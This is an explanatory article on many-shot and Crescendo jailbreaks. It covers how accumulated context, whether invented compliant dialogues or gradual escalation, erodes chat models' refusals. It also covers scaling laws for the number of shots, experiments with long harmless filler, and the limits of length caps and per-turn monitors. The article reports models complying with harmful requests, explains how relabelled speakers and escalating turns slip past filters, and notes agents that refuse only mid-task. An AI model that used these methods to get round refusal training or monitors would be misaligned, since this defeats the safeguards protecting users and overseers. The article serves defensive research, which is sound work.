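# Many-shot and Crescendo jailbreaks: how they use accumulated context, and what context limits and turn-level monitoring achieve against them

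## How a chat model reads a conversation, and where safeguards sit

A jailbreak is any input that gets an AI chat model to produce text its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks depend on the wording of a single message, but many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo depend on the text that comes before the harmful request. That text is a long run of invented examples in many-shot jailbreaking and a real, initially harmless conversation in Crescendo. Defences against them therefore include caps on length and monitors that run at every turn of a conversation, which would do little against one cleverly worded sentence. How well these defences can work depends on what a model reads when it writes a reply and who supplies that text.

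### What the model reads at each turn

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at roughly 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, this includes the conversation, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), attached documents and images, the output of any tools the model uses, and the reply the model is writing.

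A turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change between turns, so the model can follow a conversation only because the software around it supplies the earlier text again each time. According to Anthropic, the input at every turn contains all the previous history plus the current message, and the reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. If each turn adds 600 tokens, the tenth user message follows 5,400 tokens of earlier conversation. Providers can store the processed form of old text to save money, but the text still takes up room in the context window and affects the reply.

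Each message carries a role label, "user" for what the person wrote and "assistant" for what the model wrote. The model receives these labels as part of its input and has no separate memory of having written the assistant messages.

At the start of 2023, a context window held around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language account of that attack. The leading models now take about a million tokens, or roughly 600,000 to 800,000 English words.

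| Developer | Model | Context window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,050,000 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 (at most 922,000 of input) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | up to 1,000,000, input and output together |
| Google | Gemini 3.x Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite | 1,048,576 of input |

The Claude figures are for the chat product and come from Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. OpenAI's *Compare models* gives the context window size for the company's two newest general models, *All models* lists their names, and *GPT-6 Astra* gives the split between input and output. The Gemini 4 Neon figure comes from NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, a November 2026 news report that cites Google's model card.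 Google itself lists the limit for the older 3.x models.

The size of the context window is partly a product decision. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.8 a window of 500,000 tokens in chat and 1,000,000 in Claude Code, its programming tool. For paying chat users with code execution switched on, the chat product summarises earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit, so the model may then be working from a summary of the opening turns.

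### Why a refusal depends on the whole context

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token from all the text in the context so far. Refusal training changes those probabilities through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample conversations in which the assistant declines a harmful request. In reinforcement learning, they let the model answer, score the answers, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Refusal can be separated from general helpfulness. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues), the research paper behind Anthropic's account, describes "helpful-only" models, which have learned to follow instructions but have had no harmlessness training.

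This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule. After text that looks like a dangerous request, the opening words of a refusal become very likely. But the rest of the input also affects how likely they are.

In *Crescendo*, an article about their attack, Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) gave Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, a friendly sentence addressed to a man. They then added angrier and angrier sentences and tracked how likely the model was to complete the same short phrase with a swear word. The probability rose markedly as the surrounding text grew more aggressive. The experiment used one old model and a mild kind of bad behaviour, so it doesn't show how far context can move a current model on a dangerous topic. It does show why a safety check on the last message alone can miss the cause of a bad reply.

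### The two attacks

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes one long prompt containing a fictitious dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another. The prompt ends with the attacker's real request. Each invented question and answer is called a shot. When Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, five shots never worked on the tasks they tried, but 256 worked consistently. They favour in-context learning as the explanation, meaning that the model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The effect grows with the number of shots, following a power law. Their longest prompts requesting harmful material ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, which is too long for a 4,000-token context window but takes up about 7% of a million-token one.

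Crescendo builds context through a real conversation with the model, without invented dialogue. The attacker opens with an innocuous question near the topic, then asks for slightly more each turn, referring back to what the model has just written. Each message can look harmless when read alone. Russinovich and Salem compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one. Their automated version got GPT-4, which OpenAI has since shut down, to carry out 49 of 50 harmful tasks.

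Both attacks fill the context with text that makes compliance the natural continuation, but they differ in who writes the assistant's turns. In a many-shot prompt, the attacker writes all of them, and the target model responds only at the end. The input openly contains a large amount of harmful material, which a filter can look for. In Crescendo, the target model writes the assistant's replies itself. The conversation may be short, and the sign of an attack is the order of the requests, which a monitor can detect only if it has the earlier turns to compare.

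The two attacks also need different kinds of access. In a consumer chat product, the user types a new message and the product adds the earlier turns from its own records. With many programming interfaces (APIs), the customer's own software (the client) sends the whole list of messages with every request, including the ones labelled "assistant". Anil and colleagues note that plain many-shot jailbreaking requires the second kind of access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not let a user insert an invented dialogue history.

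Crescendo works with either arrangement because its conversation history is real. It fails only on systems that treat each message as a new conversation. Russinovich and Salem list this as a limitation, along with the automated version's need for API access. People can also carry out the attack by hand in an ordinary chat window, as the two researchers did.

A provider could in principle check whether the history a client sends back is authentic. Anthropic's API does this for the model's "thinking", the reasoning text that precedes an answer. It attaches a cryptographic signature to the thinking and returns an error if a client has altered the text. Forged assistant messages are a problem wherever ordinary replies have no similar check.

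### Where a defence can act

A request passes through several stages on its way to a reply, and a provider can step in at each of them.

- The length of the input. A provider can offer a smaller window, or cap the number of turns in a conversation. Anthropic calls a limit on the window the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, and says in the same passage that it would prefer a solution that lets users keep the benefits of long inputs.
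- The text of the prompt. Software can classify the prompt before the model reads it and then change it, for instance by adding a reminder about safety. Anthropic had more success with this approach against many-shot attacks than with further training.
- The model's training. Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse prompts that look like a known attack, or rely on general refusal training to carry over.
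- A monitor on inputs and outputs. This is usually a separate model that reads the conversation and can block a message or a reply. OpenAI offers developers one under the name omni-moderation, which flags potentially harmful text and images. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports using both kinds of safeguard, training that makes the model harder to talk round and automated checks designed to block harmful responses.
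- The user's account. A provider can link several conversations by the same customer, and can warn, slow down or suspend that customer.

The monitor and the model can fail separately. When Russinovich and Salem tried Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini models of the time, the attack sometimes succeeded against the model, but an output filter in the chat service then blocked the response. They confirmed this by running the same attack through the API without the content filters.

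Monitors also differ in when they run and how much they read. Turn-level monitoring runs a check at every turn, however much of the conversation that check covers. An isolated check reads only the current message or turn, while a history-aware check reads the conversation so far or keeps a running record of it. An isolated check might catch a many-shot prompt, because the whole prompt arrives in one request, but it is poorly suited to catching Crescendo until the model's reply is itself harmful.

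### How researchers count a success

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a success and what the successes were divided by.

Anil and colleagues used a refusal classifier, a program that detects refusals. They also measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, which reveals a change even when the model almost never gives that answer. Russinovich and Salem tested whether the reply fulfilled the task, using one model as a judge and a second to review the judge's reasoning and catch successes wrongly marked as failures. They also had moderation services from Google and Microsoft score the outputs for categories such as hate speech. The choice of judge matters because a reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing usable can count as a success under the refusal classifier and a failure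 under the task-based test.

Whether success is counted per attempt or per goal makes a larger difference. The rate per attempt is the share of all tries that worked, while the rate per goal is the share of harmful tasks on which at least one try worked. In an experiment on 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, Russinovich and Salem report that Crescendo had an average success rate of 56.2% against GPT-4 and a rate per goal of 98%. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In the same comparison, many-shot jailbreaking averaged 37% on GPT-4, slightly behind the 40% for PAIR, an automated method that keeps refining a single prompt. Counted by goal, many-shot was ahead, with 86% against 76%.

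A simple model explains the gap. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 89% when *p* is 20% and *k* is ten. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and for a given average *p* this makes the rate per goal lower than the formula gives, because extra attempts are redundant on easy tasks and may never succeed on hard ones. Comparing two rates per goal still requires knowing how many attempts each task received, which the *Crescendo* article does not state.

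A defence that cuts the success rate per attempt from 20% to 5% prevents three quarters of the successes, but an attacker with ten tries still has a 40% chance of getting through at least once. If the provider detects the failures and suspends the account after three, that chance falls to 14%.

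## How many examples in a prompt override refusal

A cap on prompt length stops many-shot jailbreaking only if the attack needs more shots than fit under the cap. A defender therefore needs to know how quickly the chance of a harmful answer rises with the number of shots. Anil and colleagues measured this on five models from 2023, and later studies of the attack start from their published curves.

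### What the experiments tested

A helpful-only model wrote the invented dialogues by producing hundreds of answers to requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. Each test prompt contained up to 256 of these exchanges.

The researchers used three kinds of task. The first used questions that break the usage policies of large AI developers in four categories (violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods). The second used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the attack succeeded if the model's answer displayed the trait. The third used 568 ordinary questions, including one about Cantonese opera, and the invented assistant insulted the user every time. These questions contain nothing for a model to refuse, so the insult task tests whether examples can change a model's manner as well as its refusals.

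Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The researchers also tested the personality questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They did not include Google's models, which did not provide the probabilities they needed.

For the policy-breaking questions, these are the shares of attempts on Claude 2.0 that drew a harmful answer, as judged by the refusal classifier:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
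|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

These figures only partly support the claim by Anil and colleagues that 5 shots never work and 256 work consistently. The claim about 5 shots holds up, because the classifier agreed with human labels about 98% of the time and the few successes at four shots could be classification errors. "Consistently" overstates the success rate for these questions, since between 39% and 73% of attempts worked at 205 shots, although the rates were still rising.

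The other tasks took fewer shots. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of attempts after about 8 shots, and in more than 90% after 256. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 shots were enough for all five models to adopt the behaviour almost all the time. Even for a single model, the number of examples needed to override refusal depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, using GPT-4 as the judge. A 128-shot prompt succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the benchmark's 200 standard tasks. The best result HarmBench had reported for that model was 2%, from PAIR. The 31% is close to the lowest figure in the 128-shot row above, so the attack still worked with different questions and a different judge, though less often than the deception and discrimination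 figures would suggest.

### The power law

A success rate of zero tells a defender little, because it could mean that the attack needs a few more shots or a few thousand. Anil and colleagues therefore based their law on the probabilities that the model assigned to particular harmful answers. They took the logarithm of each probability, averaged over many questions and prompts, and reversed the sign. The result is the negative log-probability, or NLL, and a lower value means that the harmful answers have become more probable. On all three kinds of task it followed the same law:

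−E[log P(harmful answer after *n* shots)] = *C*·*n*^(−*α*) + *K*

- *E* stands for the average, and *n* is the number of shots.
- *C* sets the starting difficulty. If *K* is zero, *C* is the NLL after one shot.
- *α* sets how fast the NLL falls as shots accumulate.
- *K* is the floor that the NLL approaches with unlimited shots. If it is above zero, some resistance remains however long the prompt.

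This relationship is called a power law because *n* is raised to a fixed power. When *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(NLL) = log *C* − *α* log *n*. This is a straight line with intercept log *C* and slope −*α* on a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a constant. A positive *K* makes the line bend and level off.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the parameters do: *C* is 8, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is 0. The logarithms are natural, and the harmful answer is a single word. Each of the last two columns changes one parameter.

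| Shots | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer | Probability if *C* is 16 | Probability if *α* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 14% |

Doubling *C* shifts every probability down one row, so the attacker needs four times as many shots to reach the same probability. Halving *α* doesn't change the probability after one shot, but after 256 shots it is only 14%, and reaching 37% takes 4,096 shots instead of 64. In general, when *K* is zero, lowering the NLL to *L* takes (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*) shots.

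The column with *C* at 16 also shows why log-probabilities give early warning. Between one shot and four, the probability of a harmful reply rises from about 1 in 9 million to 1 in 3,000, so a tester who sampled a hundred replies at each length would almost certainly see none. But the NLL would already have halved, from 16 to 8, and the tester could extend the line to make a forecast for 256 shots.

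Such a forecast does not directly give a success rate, because the NLL measures how probable one exact answer is. The two measures are closely linked for a yes-or-no question, but a request that calls for several paragraphs has countless possible harmful answers, each very improbable. For the policy-breaking questions, the NLLs that Anil and colleagues plotted run into the hundreds, even at prompt lengths where a third of attempts succeed. If some questions are much easier for the attacker than others, the average log-probability also understates the average probability.

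The plain law also has no value at zero shots, although researchers often describe the intercept as the model's resistance without any examples. Anil and colleagues tried a variant that fixes this, the bounded power law:

NLL = *C*(1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−*α*) + *K*

Here *n*₀ is an extra fitted parameter, and the curve stays finite when *n* is zero. This curve fit better at small numbers of shots, though the extra parameter may account for the improvement.

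*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power-law relationship in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model Meta released in 2024. This is further evidence for the power law, but it doesn't show how many examples would override refusal in the leading models of 2026, which have had several more years of safety work and accept prompts many times longer.

### What changes the intercept and what changes the slope

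Raising the intercept means the attacker needs more examples. Flattening the slope makes each additional example help less, and at a slope of zero, adding examples would not help at all. A high enough intercept may be sufficient if the context window is fixed, but a defender who expects windows to keep growing needs to change the slope.

A filter might look for the repeated speaker labels of an invented dialogue, so Anil and colleagues tested prompts that marked the speakers differently. These changes shifted the intercept but barely affected the slope, and none weakened the attack. The researchers then examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for arbitrary substitute labels came to resemble those for the real "user" and "assistant" labels, although only the surrounding text indicated which speaker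 was which. A filter that matches only the usual labels is therefore a weak defence against this attack.

The subject of the harmful request had a similar effect. Claude 2.0 resisted some of the four policy-breaking categories more than others, but the fitted exponents were much alike. Combining the attack with another published jailbreak can lower the intercept, which reduces any safety margin that depends only on a high intercept. The safety training the team tested mostly raised the intercept and left the slope nearly unchanged.

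In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have steeper slopes and to need fewer shots to reach a given probability of success. Anil and colleagues found this especially worrying because larger models could also do the most damage.

The paper's appendix makes the link with model size less certain. It reports a joint formula for shots and model size, fitted to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On two harmless benchmarks, one of questions that invite common misconceptions and one of school mathematics, the best fit used the same exponent for every model size, and only the constant term changed with size. The joint formula failed on the psychopathy questions. Whether a larger model learns faster from examples or starts from a better position seems to depend on the task and the formula used.

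### Examples on one topic, questions on another

Someone seeking dangerous information may have no genuine examples of it to put in a prompt. Anil and colleagues tested whether this protects the model by asking Claude 2.0 questions from the deception category after showing it examples from other categories. Examples from the discrimination category alone did not override refusal, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception.

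In most other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, but the success rate still rose with the number of shots. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal" jailbreak, effective even on topics its examples don't cover, but they did not build one.

The contrast between the two kinds of prompt suggests that the model picks up how broadly the assistant in the examples complies. Varied examples fit an assistant that answers anything, while examples from one category also fit an assistant that is lax about one subject. The failure of the narrow prompts is also evidence that length alone did not override refusal here, although long prompts without any harmful examples can have effects of their own. A filter that searches only for the most dangerous topics would miss some attacks, but a prompt that avoids those topics still has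 to contain a lot of other harmful material, which a broader filter could find.

### In-context learning as the explanation

If in-context learning explains the attack, as Anil and colleagues believe, learning from harmless examples should follow a similar curve. They tested this with Claude 2.0's base model on six public question sets unrelated to safety, covering general knowledge, logic and common sense. As the number of examples grew, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answers also followed power laws.

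The match is suggestive but weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A formula with three adjustable numbers can fit many smoothly falling curves, and different processes can produce power laws. The activation results add some support, because they show the model learning the roles in a dialogue from the prompt. The effect of model size adds some too, since larger models are often better at learning from examples. A shared mechanism would make defense harder, because a change that stopped the model learning from harmful examples might also stop it learning from useful ones.

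To see how a power law could arise, the researchers analysed a toy model based on induction heads. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and copies forward what came next. The toy model works in three steps:

1. Early layers condense each shot into a list of numbers, or vector.
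2. One attention head averages the vectors from all *n* shots.
3. The remaining layers combine that average with the final question and produce an answer.

Each shot contains the common pattern, such as "comply with the request", plus details of its own. As the number of shots *n* grows, the details average out, and the gap between the average and its long-run value shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as for any average of independent samples.

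In the first version of their paper, from April 2024, Anil and colleagues concluded that the success probability approaches its limit at the same rate, with an exponent of 1/2 for varied shots and 1 for identical ones. Their later NeurIPS version changes the exponent for varied shots to 1. Across many random prompts, the average is equally likely to miss in either direction, so the leading errors cancel and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. A second mechanism gives the same exponent, because some of the head's attention always goes to the token that marks the start of the text, and that token's share shrinks as shots accumulate.

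In the toy model, simple averaging can produce a power law. The researchers left it to others to check whether real models work this way. One of their own results fits the toy model poorly, because the exponents they measured on several tasks varied with model size, while the toy model's exponent is fixed.

### A theorem about long enough prompts

A year before the many-shot experiments, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. The probability of success increases with the length of the prompt.

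Their proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the badly behaved source has a small weight *w*. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which source produced the text. If the attacker's sentences are typical of the badly behaved source, and each raises the log-odds of that source by *β* on average, then its odds grow by a factor of roughly e^(*βn*) after *n* sentences. The two sources reach equal weight after about ln(1/*w*)/*β* sentences. Training that makes *w* smaller lengthens the prompt the attacker needs, but the attack remains possible unless *w* is exactly zero.

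The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model's behaviour must split into two such sources, and the badly behaved one must be clearly negative on average.
- The sources must stay distinguishable by at least *β* per sentence, however much text has come before.
- Each sentence gets a behaviour score of its own, between −1 and +1. Harm that appears only when a reader puts several innocent sentences together falls outside the framework.
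- The prompt can be as long as necessary. Wolf and colleagues note that one can restrict the mathematics to a finite context window, and a prompt of the required length may then not fit.

They extended the result to two other situations by also assuming a limit on how erratically the evidence can vary. Under that assumption, a long enough adversarial prompt can overcome a fixed safety instruction placed before it, and a user who can write only short messages can still misalign the model over many turns. They also measured some of the quantities in their theory on Llama models of the time, and observed a model converge on its badly behaved component as the prompt grew.

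The theorem explains why longer prompts might defeat safety training that only makes bad behaviour rare. It applies only to the model, not to a separate filter that reads and blocks prompts. It also depends heavily on the two-source assumption. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, but that doesn't mean it contains a coherent, badly behaved source that a prompt can strengthen, because the probability could be spread over unrelated accidents.

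### Bayesian accounts, and where they depart from the power law

Wolf and colleagues assume that a model weighs evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, starting from prior beliefs and multiplying in the probability of each new observation. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula and fitted it to real learning curves. For two patterns of behaviour, compliance (1) and refusal (2), the expected probability of another compliant example after *n* shots is:

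(*p*₁^(*kn*+1)·*ρ*₁ + *p*₂^(*kn*+1)·*ρ*₂) / (*p*₁^(*kn*)·*ρ*₁ + *p*₂^(*kn*)·*ρ*₂)

The weights *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the priors, the strength of each pattern before any examples. *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that each pattern assigns to an example of compliance, and *k* measures how much evidence one example carries. Safety training could in principle change the priors, by making compliance a less likely starting assumption, or the probabilities, by damaging the model's knowledge of how a compliant assistant behaves.

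On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest of the learning curve from the first 5% better than the two power laws of Anil and colleagues or a logistic curve. Its average error relative to the mean was 0.049, against 0.062 for the plain power law and 0.114 for the bounded one. It had no advantage when the formulas were fitted to the whole curve.

The formulas also fit real models about equally well. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the plain power law. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say the Bayesian interpretation is compatible with the models' behavior, but do not claim to have proved it.

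The formula helps interpret what safety training achieved. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the tuned model had lower priors on unsafe behaviour. With enough examples, the weight on that behaviour still climbed to its maximum and many-shot jailbreaking worked. On this account, the training had lowered the model's initial weight on the unwanted behaviour but left its knowledge of that behaviour largely intact.

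*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the approach to activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. The paper treats steering as changing the model's priors and examples as supplying evidence, and tests this idea on five sets of persona questions. It predicts that behaviour changes suddenly as the context grows and that steering shifts the point where this happens. It also uses a fitted model to forecast the point at which many-shot jailbreaking starts to work.

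The Bayesian picture differs from the power law mainly in predicting a sudden change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds of compliance start at one in a million and each shot multiplies them by 1.2. The probability of compliance is only 0.15% after 40 shots, but it reaches 10% at about 64 shots, 50% at 76 and 90% at 88. In the earlier power-law example, it was already 14% at 16 shots and only 61% at 256. If the Bayesian picture is right, a length limit is very effective just below the threshold and nearly useless just above it. Under the power law, tightening the limit reduces compliance more steadily.

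Whenever *α* is below 1, the power law also predicts more protection than the Bayesian account does from the same improvement in the starting point. In the Bayesian example, doubling the initial NLL lowers the odds from one in a million to one in a trillion and moves the halfway point from 76 shots to 152. In the power-law example, doubling *C* quadrupled the number of shots.

The attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 seems to rise more gradually than the simplest Bayesian model allows, with later shots adding much less than earlier ones. In that model, every shot carries equal evidence, so each multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. In the deception column of the first table, that factor averages about 1.08 per shot between 16 and 32 shots, but only 1.01 between 64 and 128.

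That pattern does not settle the dispute, because the table pools many questions. A model may abruptly start answering some questions after 20 shots and others after 200, and averaging these abrupt changes produces a gradual curve. Success curves for individual questions would distinguish the two accounts better than the pooled rates do. A provider could also use them to check whether a given length limit is safely below the point where the most dangerous requests begin to succeed.

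## Long contexts that contain no harmful examples

If many-shot jailbreaking works because the model picks up a pattern of compliance, an equally long prompt without that pattern should leave refusal intact. If length itself weakens refusal, the problem is wider, because ordinary users also send long documents and hold long conversations. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects and concluded that length matters more than the examples' content, but their detailed results support a weaker conclusion.

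### Same length, different filler

The experiments used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The six main models came from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, all released in 2024, so the results describe older models. The researchers chose 50 harmful requests that models refused when asked plainly, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. They ran each test five times, each time with the examples in a different order.

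To change the number of shots without changing the length, they filled the whole prompt with either 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attack succeeded on 88%, 85% and 80% of requests respectively. A sixteenfold difference in the number of shots barely mattered, which is hard to reconcile with a power law that depends only on the number of shots. But the number mattered a great deal at about 8,000 tokens, where the same three sets succeeded on 6%, 2% and 68% of requests.

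Kim and colleagues then kept the length fixed and changed the content. These are the success rates at full length for four of the six models:

| Filler | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% | 10% | 36% |
| Harmful questions and answers | 0% | 85% | 87% | 14% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 0% | 68% | 50% | 1% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 2% | 33% | 71% | 4% |
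| Meaningless questions and answers | 4% | 76% | 10% | 12% |
| Ordinary essays | 0% | 15% | 68% | 16% |
| Meaningless prose | 5% | 95% | 18% | 27% |

Harmless and even meaningless text accompanied high success rates on two of the models. The other two in the table resisted at full length, and Qwen 2.5 14B complied less often with any filler than with none. The remaining two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 72B, never went above 13%. The filler's content also mattered on the susceptible models. Meaningless prose was the most effective filler on Llama 3.1 70B but one of the least effective on Qwen 2.5 7B.

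Every prompt behind this table also opened with a jailbreak instruction. The researchers also tried an ordinary "helpful chatbot" instruction, but only with harmful examples. With that combination, the success rate at full length reached 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 78% on Llama 3.1 70B, and was 22% or lower on the other four models. The experiments therefore show that harmless filler can help an existing jailbreak, but not that it can override refusal by itself.

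Some of the effect also has little to do with length. With the jailbreak instruction in place, a single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 83%. Adding more harmless exchanges eventually lowered it. Kim and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the success rate rises early, falls, and then rebounds near the maximum length. The rebound was abrupt. With the ordinary instruction and harmful examples, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B rose from 4% at half the maximum length to 78% at the maximum.

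The researchers also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial Google model from the same period, with its safety filters off. With essays as filler, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 49% as the context grew, then fell to under 1% at the longest setting, so the longest context made the model less compliant.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction tuning, behaved as in-context learning would predict, becoming more compliant after harmful examples but not after harmless ones. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant when the examples were harmful but less resistant when they were harmless. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, which may explain part of the reversal. A model that has learned to recognise the attack can refuse because of the harmful examples, which makes harmless filler look more effective by comparison.

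### Other measurements of long inputs

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models real web documents together with requests designed to draw out unsafe answers. The 1,543 test cases averaged 5,424 words. All 16 models, none newer than 2024, gave safe answers less often with the document than without it. The share of safe answers fell from 90% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 74% to 40% for GPT-4o and from 74% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B.

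The scoring exaggerates these drops. For each long input, Lu and colleagues placed the request before the document in one run and after it in another, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. If the two outcomes were independent, a model that was safe 90% of the time would pass both runs 81% of the time, which accounts for most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop. The same calculation gives 55% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the scoring alone doesn't explain its drop to 13%.

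Two smaller experiments separated content from length. In the first, the researchers paired 400 requests with a relevant document, an irrelevant one, random words or nothing. All four models were least safe with the relevant document, while the irrelevant document and the random words had similar effects. In the second, the researchers shortened long documents to different lengths, always keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little. This suggests that the subject of the text mattered more than its length for those two models.

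Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, also found that long, harmless context made several models less likely to refuse.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools, fill their context windows as a matter of course. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to do things such as commit fraud with simulated tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens to most prompts and tested four models from 2025. With random text as padding, the refusal rates moved in different directions:

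- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. At 800,000 tokens its refusal rate was lower again.
- Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% at first and much less often later. The paper is inconsistent about how much less, with a fall to about 10% in the abstract and a fall by half in the results.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths, then more often as the prompt neared its 128,000-token limit.
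- GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout.

A lower refusal rate did not always make an agent more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, although xAI advertises a two-million-token window for it. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task may produce something that a judge counts as a refusal, so a rising refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent is safer.

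They also found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had started work. By then the agent may already have gathered information or called outside services, which a test that records only the final refusal would miss.

The four models cover a narrow range, and the researchers accessed three of them through an intermediary that may have applied its own filters. Still, these results are more recent than those of the other experiments, and they don't support a general rule that longer contexts weaken refusal. GPT-5's stability is the most encouraging result, but OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

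### OpenAI's account of long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Gizmodo reported that the statement followed a wrongful-death lawsuit brought by the parents of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user.

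This was valuable confirmation from a company that can see real conversations, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. A long conversation also contains the user's earlier arguments and the model's own replies, and either could influence the next answer.

OpenAI has since reported several improvements:

- In October 2025, it built a test from difficult long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an estimate of over 95% reliability for its latest models.
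- Ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies over an extended conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the newer model as largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant on them.
- In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

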